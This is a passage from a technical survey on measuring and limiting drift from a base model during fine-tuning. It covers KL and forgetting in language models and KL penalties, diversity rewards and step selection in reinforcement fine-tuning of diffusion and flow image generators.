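*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compares GRPO with an evolutionary method, which makes random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score best. Models were trained on Countdown with each method and tested on HellaSwag to measure forgetting of an earlier skill. Under the evolutionary method, HellaSwag accuracy fell as KL rose. Under GRPO, accuracy stayed stable over a wide range of KL, and the paper concludes that KL is a less reliable indicator of forgetting across the two methods. The GRPO result is evidence that KL can rise without forgetting. It is weaker evidence about whether forgetting can occur without a rise in KL, because GRPO caused little forgetting.

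Other work assumes the relation these experiments test. *GFT* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning produced both the largest KL and the worst forgetting, but it also used KL as its more direct measure of forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the "KL-forgetting law" in its theory.

Studies of larger models mostly compare the training methods. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated supervised fine-tuning on chemistry with Qwen 2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started with better general skills but still lost them as they learned the new task. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used solutions from Qwen3-32B to fine-tune Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT. Gemma forgot much more broadly, which the paper attributes to a poorer match with the model that wrote the solutions. The fine-tuned Qwen model even beat the reinforcement-learning models on GPQA-Diamond,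 a set of hard science questions outside the training task. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore preserve skills when its examples suit the model. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between KL and forgetting is still unknown at frontier scale.

### Adding a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning

If drift causes forgetting, penalising drift should also reduce forgetting in supervised fine-tuning. Elcock and colleagues tested this by adding a reverse-KL penalty when training two of their models, each with 3 billion parameters. The table shows the average absolute change on their behavioural tests.

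| beta | average change (points) | clearly shifted results out of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 |

The strongest penalty halved the average change, but reinforcement learning still preserved the original behaviour better. The penalty also reversed some improvements. Most of these tests measure alignment, so they are only indirect evidence about skills such as programming.

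Two other studies tested skills more directly. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, taught models new facts from documents. Supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty lost about as much instruction-following, maths and programming ability as fine-tuning without one. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that a strong KL penalty almost eliminated both forgetting and learning. Mixing in data similar to the model's earlier training data cut forgetting to about a third without reducing learning, and combining this with a KL penalty worked best.

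### Using drift as an early warning

Forward KL is convenient to monitor because its samples come from the base model, so a developer can generate them once and score them under every checkpoint.

1. Before training, sample answers from the base model to a few hundred held-out prompts from the new task. Do the same for prompts that represent important earlier skills. Store the answers with their log-probabilities.
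2. At each checkpoint, score the stored answers and compute the forward KL separately for the new task and each earlier skill.
3. Make several short pilot runs with different learning rates, and test earlier skills directly at several checkpoints. Plot the losses against KL to find the drift at which they begin for this model and task.
4. In the main run, test earlier skills in full when KL passes that level or rises suddenly. Also test them at fixed intervals and before release, even if KL stays low.

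The scheduled tests are necessary because serious losses can occur even when KL is low, as happened with Qwen on MMLU. A warning based on drift may also come too late. In one of Elcock and colleagues' supervised runs, the instruction-following score had already fallen by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint they tested, and it ended 11.8 points down. A high KL may reflect only new wording or formatting, so a developer should confirm a loss before stopping a run.

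Padmanabhan and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning did the most damage to the skills that had improved most during post-training, with a correlation of about 0.9. Maths, programming and instruction following suffered more than general knowledge. If reinforcement learning follows the same pattern, these skills should be tested first when there is time for only a few tests. The tests also need enough questions to detect small losses. With 500 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of one score is 1.8 points, so a single test of that size could easily miss a loss of 2 points.

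## Applying drift control to image generators

Reinforcement learning can damage an image generator much as it can damage a language model. A generator rewarded for legible text may learn to print the words on a blank background, or to draw nearly the same picture for every random seed. Developers use the same remedy, a penalty on drift from the base model. But nobody can compute the probability of a finished image under most of these models, so developers usually apply the penalty to the steps that produce the image.

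### From noise to an image

A diffusion model starts from random noise, x<sub>T</sub>, and removes a little of it at each of T steps until it reaches a finished image, x₀. At each step, a network takes the current noisy image and the prompt and predicts the mean of the next, slightly cleaner image. The sampler then adds a small amount of fresh noise. Each step is therefore a draw from a normal distribution:

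$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\,|\,x_t)=\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big).$$

A flow model instead predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the noisy image should move. Training uses blends of an image x₀ and noise ε, usually x<sub>t</sub> = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, for which the velocity is ε − x₀. To generate an image, the sampler follows the predicted velocity back from t = 1 to t = 0. It normally adds no fresh noise, so the same starting noise gives the same image. Flow-GRPO (2025), which brought GRPO to flow models, made the sampling steps random to allow exploration.

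Reinforcement learning can treat each denoising step as an action, with a reward only for the finished image. Anil and colleagues point out that a language model gives the probability of a whole answer directly, while a diffusion model gives only the probability of each step. Many paths can lead to the same image, so computing the image's probability would require adding up the probabilities of all of them.

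### The drift of one step

Suppose the trained model and the reference add the same amount of noise and differ only in their predicted means. Let Δ = μ<sub>θ</sub> − μ<sub>ref</sub>, and write a sample from the trained model as x = μ<sub>θ</sub> + σε. The log ratio of the two densities is then

$$\frac{\|x-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2-\|x-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{\|\Delta\|^2+2\sigma\,\varepsilon\cdot\Delta}{2\sigma^2}.$$

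The noise ε averages to zero, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}_t=\frac{\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$

If the squared difference is 0.04 and the variance is 0.1, the drift in one step is 0.04/(2 × 0.1) = 0.2 nats. Ten such steps add up to 2 nats. The squared difference is summed over all the numbers that represent the image, so for an image of 65,536 numbers, a shift of about 0.0008 in each gives a squared difference of 0.04.

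Like the full-vocabulary sum for a language model, this formula gives the exact drift of a step from a given noisy image, whereas the log ratio of a single sample would have a standard deviation of 0.63 nats in this example. The software still has to average over the noisy images that the trained model passes through.

The result depends on how much noise the sampler adds. If the variance is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the same difference in means gives 2 nats per step. Path drifts from samplers with different noise settings are therefore not comparable. The formula also cannot be used for a sampler that adds no noise.

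### From the path to the finished image

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, use the standard objective for this setting, which subtracts a multiple of the summed step drifts from the reward. The sum is the drift of the whole path. It splits into two parts:

$$\sum_t\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}_t]=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{1:T}|x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{1:T}|x_0)\big)\Big].$$

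Path drift is the drift of the finished images plus a term that measures how differently the fine-tuned and base models arrive at the same image. This term can't be negative, so path drift is an upper bound on the drift of the finished images. The starting noise adds nothing to path drift because both models draw it from the same distribution.

The bound can be very loose. For example, suppose a toy sampler generates an image that is a single number. It starts from normal noise with a variance of 1 and adds fresh noise with a variance of 0.1 at each of ten steps. If training shifts the mean up by 0.2 at every odd step and down by 0.2 at every even step, the path drift is 2 nats, but the shifts cancel and the finished images have exactly the same distribution as before. If training instead shifts the mean up by 0.2 at every step, the path drift is again 2 nats, but the final mean moves by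 2 and the final variance is 2, so the finished images drift by 1 nat. A path penalty is the same in both cases. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) make this their main objection to the usual penalty in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*.

The path penalty also changes the optimum, a problem Anil and colleagues describe as a bias from the starting noise. Suppose half of the starting noise always leads the base model to a good image, with a reward of 1, and the other half always leads to a bad one, with a reward of 0. At beta = 1, 73% of images in the tilted distribution are good. A model under a path penalty stays at 50%, because fine-tuning can't change the distribution of starting noise, and the base model gives zero probability to every path from the bad half to a good image.

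Anil and colleagues avoid both problems by generating images with the base model, filtering the finished images for high rewards and training on the ones they keep as ordinary data. If they keep the better of every two images, the kept images follow a tilted distribution that uses the logarithm of the reward's percentile in place of the reward. By the best-of-n formula, that distribution drifts by 0.19 nats from the base model. The filter sets the drift of the target images, so nobody has to compute the images' probabilities.

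### From DPOK to Flow-GRPO

Two methods from 2023, DPOK by Fan and colleagues and DDPO, both treated denoising steps as actions, but only DPOK penalised the diffusion model's path drift. Passaro and colleagues cite DPOK for the upper bound. Anil and colleagues report that later work found training without a penalty unstable at large scale, and that the path penalty had given mediocre results in earlier tests.

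Flow-GRPO provides stronger evidence for the penalty. Two of its experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open flow model, on tasks that software can score. GenEval checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number, colours and positions. The text task uses character recognition (OCR) to check whether the requested words are legible. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the results below. The last three columns show scores from models that predict human ratings, applied to images for a separate set of prompts.

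| model | task score | aesthetics | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 0.63 (GenEval), 0.59 (text) | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| GenEval, KL penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| text, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| text, KL penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 |

The penalty cost almost no task reward and prevented most of the loss in predicted quality.

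The comparison looks different after a fixed amount of training. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained the same base model on GenEval for 2,000 steps. GRPO reached 0.95 without a penalty and 0.81 with a penalty of beta = 0.01. The two results are compatible if the penalty mainly slows training. At equal steps, the penalised model may produce better images simply because it has learned less, so methods need to be compared at equal reward.

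Passaro and colleagues choose reward thresholds in advance. For each of three random seeds, they evaluate the first checkpoint that reaches a given threshold, and they count a setting as successful only if all three seeds reach it.

### Measures of image drift and variety

ImageReward and PickScore score one image at a time, so a model that generates the same excellent image for every seed still scores well. Detecting this failure requires measures that compare sets of images. Most of these measures compare features that a pretrained network extracts from each image.

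The Fréchet distance compares the mean and covariance of the features in two sets. For a single feature, it equals

$$(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2.$$

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images using the mean and covariance of their Inception network features. For a single feature, it adds the squared difference in means to the squared difference in standard deviations. A set with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is therefore at a distance of 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 from one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.6. When one set comes from the fine-tuned model and the other from the base model, FID measures drift in the finished images, but it misses differences between distributions that share the same mean and covariance.

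Small samples inflate the Fréchet distance. Passaro and colleagues use 64 images per prompt, and even two sets of that size from the same model would have a distance above zero. A developer can estimate this inflation by measuring the distance between two sets from the base model.

DreamSim is a network trained to match human judgements of visual similarity. DreamSim diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity between the features of two images for the same prompt. The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different images in a set. It takes the matrix of pairwise similarities, divides it by the number of images n, and computes

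$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big),$$

where the λ<sub>i</sub> are the matrix's eigenvalues. The score is 1 if all the images are identical and n if they have nothing in common. The table assumes a large set of images, in which images of different kinds have a similarity of zero.

| images | DreamSim diversity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| all of one kind | 0 | 1 |
| two kinds, 90% and 10% | 0.18 | 1.38 |
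| two kinds, equally common | 0.50 | 2 |
| four kinds, equally common | 0.75 | 4 |

Neither measure involves the base model or the quality of the images, so distorted images can also count as variety.

A weak KL penalty can preserve quality without preserving much variety. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward. GRPO reached nearly the same normalised reward with a KL penalty (0.741) as without one (0.735). Without the penalty, DreamSim diversity fell from 0.647 in the base model to 0.376, and the Vendi score fell from 72.7 to 36.2. With the penalty, they fell to 0.401 and 39.1, so it prevented less than a tenth of the loss on either measure.

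Liu and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to both the objective, whose optimum narrows as the penalty weight beta falls, and on-policy sampling. The penalty applies only to images that the current model produces, so once the model stops producing some kind of image, the penalty cannot bring it back.

### Penalising some images more than others

A uniform penalty also affects images whose high rewards are justified. GARDO, a method from He et al., applies the penalty only where the reward looks unreliable. It calculates each image's uncertainty by taking the share of the batch that the image beats on the training reward and subtracting the average share it beats under two other reward models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on legible text but only 20% and 30% on the other two measures has an uncertainty of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. One that beats 95%, 90% and 80% has an uncertainty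 of 0.10. GARDO penalises roughly the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty.

GARDO also resets its reference to the current policy when the measured KL exceeds a threshold or after a maximum number of steps. As with other resets, the total drift from the base model then has no fixed limit.

A third component rewards variety. If an image scores above its group's average, GARDO multiplies its advantage by the distance to the nearest other image in the group, measured with features from the DINOv3 vision network. Images below the average aren't adjusted this way, so the model isn't rewarded for strange but poor images. The table gives the results after 2,000 steps on GenEval. HPSv3 is another model of human preference, and diversity is the average distance between image features, multiplied by 100.

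| method | GenEval | HPSv3 | diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, beta = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety component | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The penalised GRPO run also did not divide rewards by their standard deviation. He et al. found that this change alone slightly reduced reward hacking. When all images in a group score almost the same, the division turns meaningless differences into large updates.

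GARDO clearly improves on unpenalised GRPO at the same GenEval score of 0.95. The ordinary penalty gives the highest HPSv3 but a much lower task score. GARDO's HPSv3 remains below the base model's, so selective penalties reduced the damage without removing it. The gain in diversity is harder to judge because the diversity measure resembles the feature distance that GARDO rewards.

The researchers also tested whether the penalty prevents a model from learning something new. They trained models to draw one to nine objects, then asked for ten. The base model succeeded 1% of the time. After 2,000 steps, GRPO succeeded 9% of the time at beta = 0.04, 27% at 0.01 and 28% without a penalty, while GARDO reached 38%. A strong penalty therefore limited generalisation as well as the training score.

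Centred reward distillation, a method from Zhu and colleagues, scales each image's penalty coefficient by its raw reward, which lies between 0 and 1. An image with a reward of 0.2 gets a fifth of the full coefficient. The model can therefore freely change how it generates low-scoring images but has less room to exploit the reward once it scores well. If the average reward rises from 0.63 to 0.93, the average coefficient rises by almost half. GARDO does not penalise a high-scoring image if other reward models agree with its score, whereas this rule penalises every high-scoring image, including those that deserve the score.

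Like DPO, the method treats beta times the log ratio of policy to reference as an implied reward. At the optimum, this differs from the actual reward only by a constant for each prompt. Subtracting the group's weighted average from both rewards removes the constant, so the researchers train the model to make the centred implied rewards match the centred actual rewards. They estimate each log ratio by adding noise to a finished image and comparing how well the trained model and a reference predict the velocity.

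This comparison uses a slowly moving reference, while the penalty uses the fixed base model. When the moving reference followed the policy too quickly, training sped up but the KL from the base model became unstable. On the text task, the images collapsed to plain words on flat backgrounds.

Choosing a fixed reference also means choosing a sampling setting for it. Image generators usually use classifier-free guidance, which compares the predictions with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Zhu and colleagues train their model without guidance to save computation, but the base model can produce much worse images without it, so they penalise distance from the guided base model. Without any reward, this penalty would teach the model to imitate guidance.

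At a text score of 0.92, centred reward distillation reaches an ImageReward of 0.87 and a PickScore of 22.40, both slightly below Flow-GRPO with its penalty. On GenEval, its aesthetics score is higher than Flow-GRPO's (5.44 against 5.25), but its reward is lower (0.93 against 0.95), so this is not a comparison at equal reward. Its practical advantage is speed, and in the researchers' ablation, scaling the penalty by reward made training faster with little visible loss of quality.

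### The method called DRIFT

Liu and colleagues tackle the loss of variety with a method named DRIFT, whose capitals stand for "DiveRsity-Incentivized Reinforcement Fine-Tuning" and do not refer to distance from the base model. The method has three parts:

1. For each prompt, it generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on the half that lie closest together around a central image. Leaving out outliers keeps extreme rewards from dominating the update.
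2. It adds noise to the numerical representation of the prompt, with more noise in the early denoising steps, when the model settles the overall layout.
3. It rewards each image for being unlike the others in its group, as measured by DreamSim, and caps this bonus.

The bonus at each denoising step is the change in diversity from one noisy image to the next. Over all the steps, these changes add up to the diversity of the finished image, apart from a discount factor, so the software never has to measure the diversity of a noisy image.

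Liu and colleagues present a theorem that such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. The usual guarantee requires the added quantity to be zero at the end of the path, but here the whole bonus comes from the end. For example, an image that earns 0.9 plus a diversity bonus of 0.3 has a higher total than one that earns 1.0 with no bonus. DRIFT can therefore change which images are best, which is probably necessary for a method that aims to prevent collapse.

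In the PickScore experiment on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DRIFT reached a reward of 0.913, a DreamSim diversity of 0.469 and a Vendi score of 44.0. GRPO with a KL penalty scored lower on all three. The paper reports diversity gains of 3.88% to 81.42% "at matched alignment", but these figures are averages over baselines whose rewards differed from DRIFT's. The mismatch doesn't favour DRIFT, since its rewards were the highest in each group. The 81.42% figure exaggerates the practical gain, however. It comes from a measure of how much of the base model's variety remains, on which DRIFT scored 0.17, the baselines 0.07 to 0.14, and the base model 1.00.

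In separate tests of the first two parts, training on images with closely grouped rewards gave 9% to 31% more diversity than training on images with widely spread rewards, and prompt noise during training added 3% to 15%. Adding the same noise only when generating images had no noticeable effect. The method needs more computation because it discards half of the images it generates and measures diversity.

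### Rewards based on the whole distribution

Passaro and colleagues generalise this approach with distributional functional rewards. A developer first chooses a measure of how far the generated images as a whole have moved from the base model's. Each image receives an extra reward according to how quickly that measure would fall if the model produced the image slightly more often. The optimum is still a tilted distribution, but its reward depends on what the model currently generates.

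Their main choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs only a distance between images. The extra reward is

$$r_{\text{MMD}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_\theta}\big[d(x,x')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[d(x,y)\big].$$

The first term favours images unlike the model's other images, and the second favours images like those of the base model. Suppose there are only two possible images, a distance of 1 apart, and the base model produces them equally often. If training has raised the first image's share to 90%, that image receives a reward of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, while the rarer image receives 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The difference pushes the model back towards equal shares, where both rewards are zero.

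The researchers also test a reward based on the Fréchet distance and one based on DreamSim. The DreamSim reward only pushes images apart, so it is essentially the same as DRIFT's bonus. If the base model produced two images in a 9:1 ratio, the MMD reward would be zero at that ratio, while a purely repulsive reward would still favour the rarer image.

They add these rewards to RAM, a fast method that works on finished images. RAM generates images, adds noise to them again and trains the network to predict the velocity, weighting each image according to its reward. Its drift penalty is the squared difference between the velocities that the trained and base models predict. With suitable weights over the denoising steps, this penalty equals the path drift, but RAM uses simpler weights and artificially noised images, so the penalty matches the path drift less closely. The researchers keep it alongside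 the new rewards because it stabilises training.

The table compares checkpoints at a GenEval score of 0.95. Drift is the Fréchet distance between each checkpoint's images and the base model's, computed from Inception features. The diversity measure uses a version of DreamSim that none of the methods trained on. DiffusionNFT is another method that trains on finished images.

| method | drift | diversity | speed relative to Flow-GRPO |
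|---|---|---|---|
| base model | – | 0.302 | – |
| Flow-GRPO | 114.3 | 0.155 | 1 |
| DiffusionNFT | 144.4 | 0.109 | 24 |
| RAM, beta = 1 | 132.9 | 0.163 | 52 |
| RAM, beta = 2 | 117.0 | 0.170 | 57 |
| RAM, beta = 3 | 113.2 | 0.184 | 44 |
| RAM with MMD reward, beta = 2 | 111.2 | 0.200 | 41 |
| RAM with Fréchet reward, beta = 2 | 111.0 | 0.199 | 36 |
| RAM with DreamSim reward, beta = 2 | 114.6 | 0.218 | 40 |

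Strengthening the ordinary penalty reduced drift and preserved more variety at the same reward, but at beta = 4, RAM never reached the reward threshold of 0.95. The new rewards preserved more variety than the best setting of the ordinary penalty. They also reduced drift more at this threshold, but that difference is within the variation between seeds. Even the most diverse fine-tuned model lost 28% of the base model's diversity.

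The difference was clearer at a GenEval score of 0.96. RAM reached that score only at beta = 2, with a drift of 119.9 and a diversity of 0.174. The MMD reward gave a drift of 110.8 and a diversity of 0.196, and the DreamSim reward gave 114.5 and 0.225. Passaro and colleagues tried only whole-number values of beta, so a value between 2 and 3 might have narrowed the gap.

On the text task, the ordinary penalty did much more than in Liu and colleagues' GRPO experiment. At a score of 0.96, raising beta from 2 to 5 cut RAM's drift from 219 to 137 and raised its diversity from 0.128 to 0.192, about halfway back to the base model's 0.258, but doubled the training time. Adding the DreamSim reward at beta = 5 raised diversity to 0.224 in about the same time but left drift unchanged. The MMD reward, with beta at 4, lowered drift to 125 but raised diversity only to 0.197. Developers may therefore prefer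 the DreamSim reward for varied images and the MMD reward for images closer to the base model's.

The extra rewards add 3–9% to the time for each training step. Total training time rises by more, because the model also needs more steps. With the MMD reward, training took about 40% longer to reach a GenEval score of 0.95 than RAM at the same beta, though only 7% longer than RAM at beta = 3. The MMD reward needs eight base-model images per prompt and no separate feature network. Passaro and colleagues acknowledge that rewards which pull towards the base model also preserve its biases, and that the new weight must be tuned together with beta. They tested the method on only one image model.

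### Changing only some of the steps

Developers can also limit drift by restricting which denoising steps they train. Researchers disagree about which steps those should be.

Anil and colleagues train only the early, noisy steps and let the base model finish the image. The final reward is hard to predict from an early, noisy image. In their molecule experiment, the variance in reward left unexplained by the noisy state was 0.134 at the start, 0.131 halfway and 0.085 with a quarter of the steps left. But the distribution is simpler at high noise, so it is easier to learn. Training only up to an intermediate step balances these two effects. The method improved Stable Diffusion 2 by 8.81% on a measure of how well images match their prompts.

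Kang and colleagues give the early steps less influence. They argue that each early step has little effect on the finished image and that predictions of the final reward are unreliable at that stage. Their method multiplies the reward at each step by a discount factor raised to the number of steps remaining, but keeps the KL penalty at full strength. With a factor of 0.9 and 50 steps, the reward counts for 0.6% as much at the first step as at the last, so the early steps stay close to the base model.

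In *iADD*, Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view of the early steps and use no KL penalty. They argue that changing an early step alters the finished image more than changing a later one, and that training fewer steps leaves the model fewer ways to collapse. Their method trains 5 of 20 steps at first, then 10, 15 and finally all 20. It also discards unpromising paths during generation and branches the promising ones.

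One experiment compared training on a few sampling steps with training on all of them by measuring how much the sampler contracts the space of possible images. Training on fewer steps reduced the contraction by 1,605 nats, 3.7 times the standard error. At similar rewards, training on five steps chosen from the whole sampling path also preserved more variety than training on the last five. Contraction measures variety only indirectly, because it doesn't distinguish changes in background texture from changes in subject.

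iADD combined with GRPO scored higher than DanceGRPO, another version of GRPO for images, on prompts about animals doing human activities. It scored 0.413 against 0.389 on prompt matching, and 0.778 against 0.762 on the visual distance between images for the same prompt. This supports the claim that variety can survive without a KL penalty. The main comparisons include no run with the penalty, so they are not evidence that it is useless. A direct test would train the same steps with and without the penalty and compare checkpoints at equal reward.
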